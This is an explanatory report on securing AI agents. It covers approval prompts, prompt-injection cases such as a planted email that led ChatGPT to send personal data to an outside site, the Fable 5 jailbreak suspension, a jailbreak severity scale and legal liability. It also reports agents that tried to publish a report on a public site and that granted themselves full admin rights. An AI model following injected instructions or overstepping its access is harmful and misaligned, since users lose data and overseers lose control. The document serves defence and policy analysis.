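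Approval prompts can also fail to show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a command to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), judging an action may require facts that aren't part of it. The paper also cites work showing that an agent may execute something different from what the user approved.

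People seem to pay more attention to some requests than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although plans may need correcting more often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Turning on automatic approval therefore doesn't always mean that a user has stopped watching.

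An invoice assistant should therefore ask for approval rarely and show the manager what she needs to decide. From a prompt such as "Pay €4,800 to this account?", she can't see that last month's payment went to a different account. Ordinary code can compare the account numbers and ask her only when they differ, showing both along with an instruction to phone the supplier. If 3 of 200 invoices have new account details, she gets 3 questions instead of 200. The payment service must then send exactly the amount she approved to the account she approved.

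### What would have contained recent incidents

In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that used all three parts of the lethal trifecta. An email disguised as a meeting follow-up contained instructions for the assistant to find an employee's name and address in the mailbox and submit them to an outside website. When a user asked for research on the day's emails, the attack worked in half of the tests. Restricting the assistant to approved destinations would have contained the attack, as would the FIDES confidentiality rule. OpenAI now uses Safe Url, which is designed to detect when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

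Controls in ordinary code can also have flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that the company Manifold Security found a way for any other browser extension to make Claude for Chrome read a user's email, documents and calendar. Claude for Chrome starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that the click was real, so another extension could fake one. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", this happened silently. The attack didn't depend on deceiving the model, so a more resistant model would not have helped. Checking the click would have stopped the attack, and giving the assistant access to fewer accounts would have limited the damage.

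The same controls limit mistakes that involve no attacker. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic's classifier caught both. Blocking outside destinations would have stopped the publication even if the classifier had missed it, and a login that can't grant administrative roles would have prevented the second mistake.

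### The comparison with human staff

Companies already rely on employees whom outsiders can deceive. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company sets fixed limits on refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the same controls a company would place on a human in its position. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, Steve Wilson of the security company Exabeam similarly compares agents to insiders who might be manipulated.

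The comparison supports using fixed limits, but limits designed for people may be too loose for models. A lie that works on one clerk may fail on the next, who has different habits and may have heard about the trick. Copies of a model share the same weights, so an email that deceives one copy is likely to deceive many others. An attacker can also test attacks on a private account until one works, which would be hard to do with a firm's staff.

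Some attacks also carry over to other companies' models. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test several agents, used injections tuned against Claude Opus 4.7. The injections succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access and no automatic review. They succeeded 0.09% of the time against newer Claude models without safeguards, so a new version can remove a weakness that earlier versions shared.

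Identical copies also help defenders, because one fix can protect all of them at once. Until then, a limit on each conversation does little to cap the total loss. If an agent may refund up to €100 per customer, a trick that works from 10,000 accounts can cost the company €1 million. The company therefore also needs its payment system to limit total refunds per hour or per day across all copies of the agent.

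## Deciding whether to deploy a system that can be broken

If an attacker hijacks an invoice assistant, ordinary code can still block the payment, because money moves only when another program sends it. When the text itself is the harm, there is no later step for code to block. If a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the explanation can't be taken back once the wrong person has read it.

The UK AI Security Institute has evidence that such text can make a difference. It had people without a scientific background write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean about one in three of the AI users did. Carrying out the plan in a laboratory is a separate obstacle.

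Wrong advice can do harm in the same way. Suppose a hospital assistant summarises research for a doctor, and someone has planted a false warning about a standard drug in one of the papers. Without using a tool or breaking a rule, the assistant repeats the warning, the doctor stops the drug, and the patient gets worse. Code can catch a few such errors, for example by comparing a recommended dose with the permitted range, but it can't judge whether a treatment suits a patient.

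### What remains when code cannot help

The developer or operator can still make attacks more expensive, detect them, restrict who may use the system, or decide not to deploy it.

The first two work best together. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts on Astra were independent, 50 attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of success. If OpenAI closed each account after five attempts, the attacker would need about 15 accounts on average to succeed. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are rough, but they show how detection makes a low success rate more useful. Detection does not stop an attacker who needs only one answer and gets it on the first try.

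Detection also requires access to what customers write, and many businesses don't want a supplier to keep their data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system meant to avoid this conflict by combining automated monitoring with zero data retention.

A developer that restricts access can apply strict filters to strangers and looser ones to people with a good reason to ask. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for vetted security teams. The company's public models block most cybersecurity work, because the skills that help a defender fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. But vetting can fail, and an attacker can steal an approved user's account.

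Withholding a model avoids its risks but also gives up its benefits. This makes the most sense when the possible harm is severe and irreversible and people can't easily get the same help elsewhere.

### Putting numbers on the risk

When each failure has a price, an operator can estimate the yearly loss. Suppose an agent reads a million documents a day, one in 10,000 is hostile, and 0.2% of attacks succeed, which is the single-attempt rate that Anthropic measured for Opus 5 on one benchmark. Then

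1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.002 × 365 = 73 successful attacks a year.

If code caps the loss from each successful attack at $100, the expected cost is $7,300 a year. If each successful attack costs $1 million, the expected cost is $73 million a year. If the agent saves one cent per document, or $3.65 million a year, it is clearly worth deploying in the first case but not in the second, even though the model is the same.

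A better model could in principle make deployment acceptable in the second case. To expect only one successful attack in ten years, the operator would need an attack success rate of about 1 in 365,000. Showing this at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 1.1 million independent test attacks without a single success, which is much harder than capping the loss.

The estimate assumes that 0.2% is constant, like the failure rate of a machine part. But attackers can search for an injection that works and then send it repeatedly. Suppose they find one that works half the time and use it in all 100 hostile documents each day.

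| | Successes a year | Cost at $100 each | Cost at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers don't adapt | 73 | $7,300 | $73 million |
| Attackers reuse an injection that works half the time | 18,250 | $1.8 million | $18 billion |

The cap also gives attackers less reason to send hostile documents. If they gain what the victim loses, a 0.2% success rate makes each document worth an average of 20 cents to them with the cap and $2,000 without it. Without the cap, they would probably send far more than 100 documents a day and aim them at the most valuable targets.

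An operator can cap its losses without relying on an estimate of how often attacks succeed, by limiting the total amount the agent can pay. If the payment system stops the agent's payments once they reach $1,000 in a day, the operator can't lose more than $365,000 a year to fraudulent payments, however well the attackers adapt. But the limit also restricts legitimate payments, so it suits only an agent that moves little money.

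No such limit exists for dangerous knowledge. Nobody knows how many people would misuse an answer about a weapon, how many of them would succeed, or how much damage they would do. Multiplying guesses at these numbers can produce almost any estimate, so the decision to deploy a model with such knowledge depends heavily on which standard the decision-maker applies.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted a leading commercial model because of a reported jailbreak. Two months earlier, Anthropic had judged the model Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Fable 5, with strong filters, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted organisations.

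Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities its filters should have kept it from discussing. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon reported this to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did on 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

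The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

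That evening, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without approval. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, said the company suspected that no developer could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic had therefore tried to ensure that any jailbreak would either be narrow or take a lot of resources to find, and it kept customer data for 30 days to detect and stop successful attacks. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic described Amazon's method as essentially asking the model to read some code and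 fix its flaws, and said other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases by every leading developer.

Officials gave several reasons for the order. One told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none exceeded Mythos's level of ability. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said that fixing the problem or pausing access would have prevented the order. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official accused Anthropic of "recklessness". *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. The evidence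 for this suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it with the company.

Anthropic and the government then spent two weeks reviewing Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

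The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its leading models before release.

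### Two standards for the same jailbreak

Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it added to the tools attackers already had. On the public evidence, it added very little. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. She called the government's response "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic gave her the report and ran the comparison with other models, so neither piece of evidence is fully independent of Anthropic.

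The administration seems to have given more weight to what the filters were blocking. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* explains that this was reasonable because Anthropic itself had decided that the model without safeguards was too dangerous for the public. If people could easily get past the safeguards, the public version might be dangerous too. On this view, even a harmless breach matters because it suggests that worse ones may be possible.

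Anthropic responds that it sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak can get into this margin without reaching anything dangerous. Testers can find out whether Amazon's method could go further by trying it on requests for serious attacks. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos-level models. It also reports that government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

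Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. No developer could have met that standard, and the government eventually accepted instead a filter that stops one known technique almost every time, along with a promise of earlier testing. This amounts to a third standard, under which a developer must fix the serious weaknesses that testers find and give the government a chance to look for them. Developers can meet this standard, but only with some agreement on which weaknesses are serious.

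### Grading a jailbreak

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines scores on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
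- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

Two invented cases illustrate the criteria. In the mild case, a forum post shows how to make a model identify one old flaw in an abandoned website plug-in. In the severe case, someone publishes a short prompt that makes a model find unknown flaws in many kinds of hospital software and write working attacks on them.

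| Criterion | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, because free scanners already find the flaw | Very high, because even experts would need far longer without the model |
| Breadth | One flaw | Many programs and kinds of flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low, because it takes careful prompting and dozens of attempts | High, because it works on the first attempt |
| Discoverability | High, because the method is public | High, because the method is public |
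| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The mild case gets the lowest rating even though anyone can find the method, because scoring stops when the capability gain is zero. The severe case gets the highest score on every scale. If only a trusted researcher knew the prompt, its discoverability score would fall to zero, which could lower the rating. A lower rating makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but someone else might find the same prompt the next day.

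Reviewers may raise the level set by the total but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals one critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak. This discretion partly answers an objection in AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, which points out that limited jailbreaks aimed at high-risk subjects are still dangerous.

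The draft scale largely adopts Anthropic's side of the June dispute. If weaker models can do everything that Amazon's method got Fable 5 to do, the capability gain is zero and the method gets the lowest rating. The four criteria hardly address what else might get through, so an official worried about that would have to argue for raising the level.

Ratings also change as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it before any other tool could find it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. A company can therefore lower the ratings of its rivals' jailbreaks by releasing an equally capable model without safeguards, although this makes nobody safer. The scale measures how much danger one jailbreak adds, so governments need another measure for the total.

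The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system in November modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities.

### Testing, updating and recovering

Approval before release covers only the attacks that testers know about. FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, but AI Frontiers reports that one exists and has made the model help with cyberattacks. NIST therefore advises that, for as long as a system is in use, operators have testers look constantly for new attacks, update the safeguards against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The record of broken defences strongly supports this advice, though Vassilev's proof adds only weak support.

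In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang, the chief technology officer of 1Password, recommends automatically running a set of prepared attacks whenever a team adopts a new model, changes a prompt or reconfigures an agent. This catches old weaknesses that a change has reopened. It won't find new ones, so the operator still needs people or programs that invent attacks. Updates also need testing for usefulness, because a filter that stops a new jailbreak may also block legitimate work, as the one for Fable 5 did.

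NIST's stated goal is to make a new attack cost more than attackers can spend. To deter criminals who want money, an attack only has to cost more than it earns, and an operator can achieve this by strengthening the model or by reducing what they could steal. These measures may not deter a government or a terrorist group that isn't looking for profit. Recovery is also limited, because a bank can sometimes reverse a payment but instructions can't be taken back once the model has given them out.

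### How much time safeguards buy

The UK AI Security Institute expects safeguards only to delay misuse, because the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly and someone will eventually release one with weak protection. Strong safeguards on the leading models can create what the institute calls an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about an ability but most attackers can't yet use it.

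Mythos Preview is a test of this argument. Anthropic limited it to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about five months later, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete cyberattacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64–100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the delay they report fits the institute's earlier estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months.

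A five-month delay is useful if defenders can act that quickly. Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix, and the count of 10,000 doesn't show how often that happened. Preparing for a new disease takes much longer than updating software, so the same delay would help less in biology. The case for withholding a model is therefore strongest when defenders have a specific plan for using the delay.

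### Legal duties, and who pays

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their use. Where appropriate, developers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. The Act does not require perfect resistance, so a successful jailbreak does not by itself prove that the developer broke the law. A developer that never tested for known attacks would find it much harder to show that it had complied.

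The duty covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A model that decides whether a person gets a loan usually counts, while an agent that pays a firm's invoices generally doesn't. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to no later than December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies should check the timetable in force before relying on any of these dates.

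When an attacker hijacks a bank's agent, a customer who loses money will usually seek compensation from the bank. Under the UK's payment rules, for example, a bank must generally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. Whether the bank can then recover the money from the company that supplied the agent or the model depends largely on their contracts. Liability is less clear if the agent belongs to the customer, who may have given it permission to make payments but never intended this one.

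Suppliers have little reason to accept the risk of a successful injection. In *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, Constantin (2026) interviewed Mick McNeil, whose company sells banks a system for controlling agents. "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection," he said, so his company assumes that one will get through and limits what the agent can reach. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, has cautioned that firms developing such agents might have to obtain a licence from it, which would bring some suppliers under direct supervision. A bank that can't pass on its losses should set the agent's payment limits itself, based on how much it can afford to lose.
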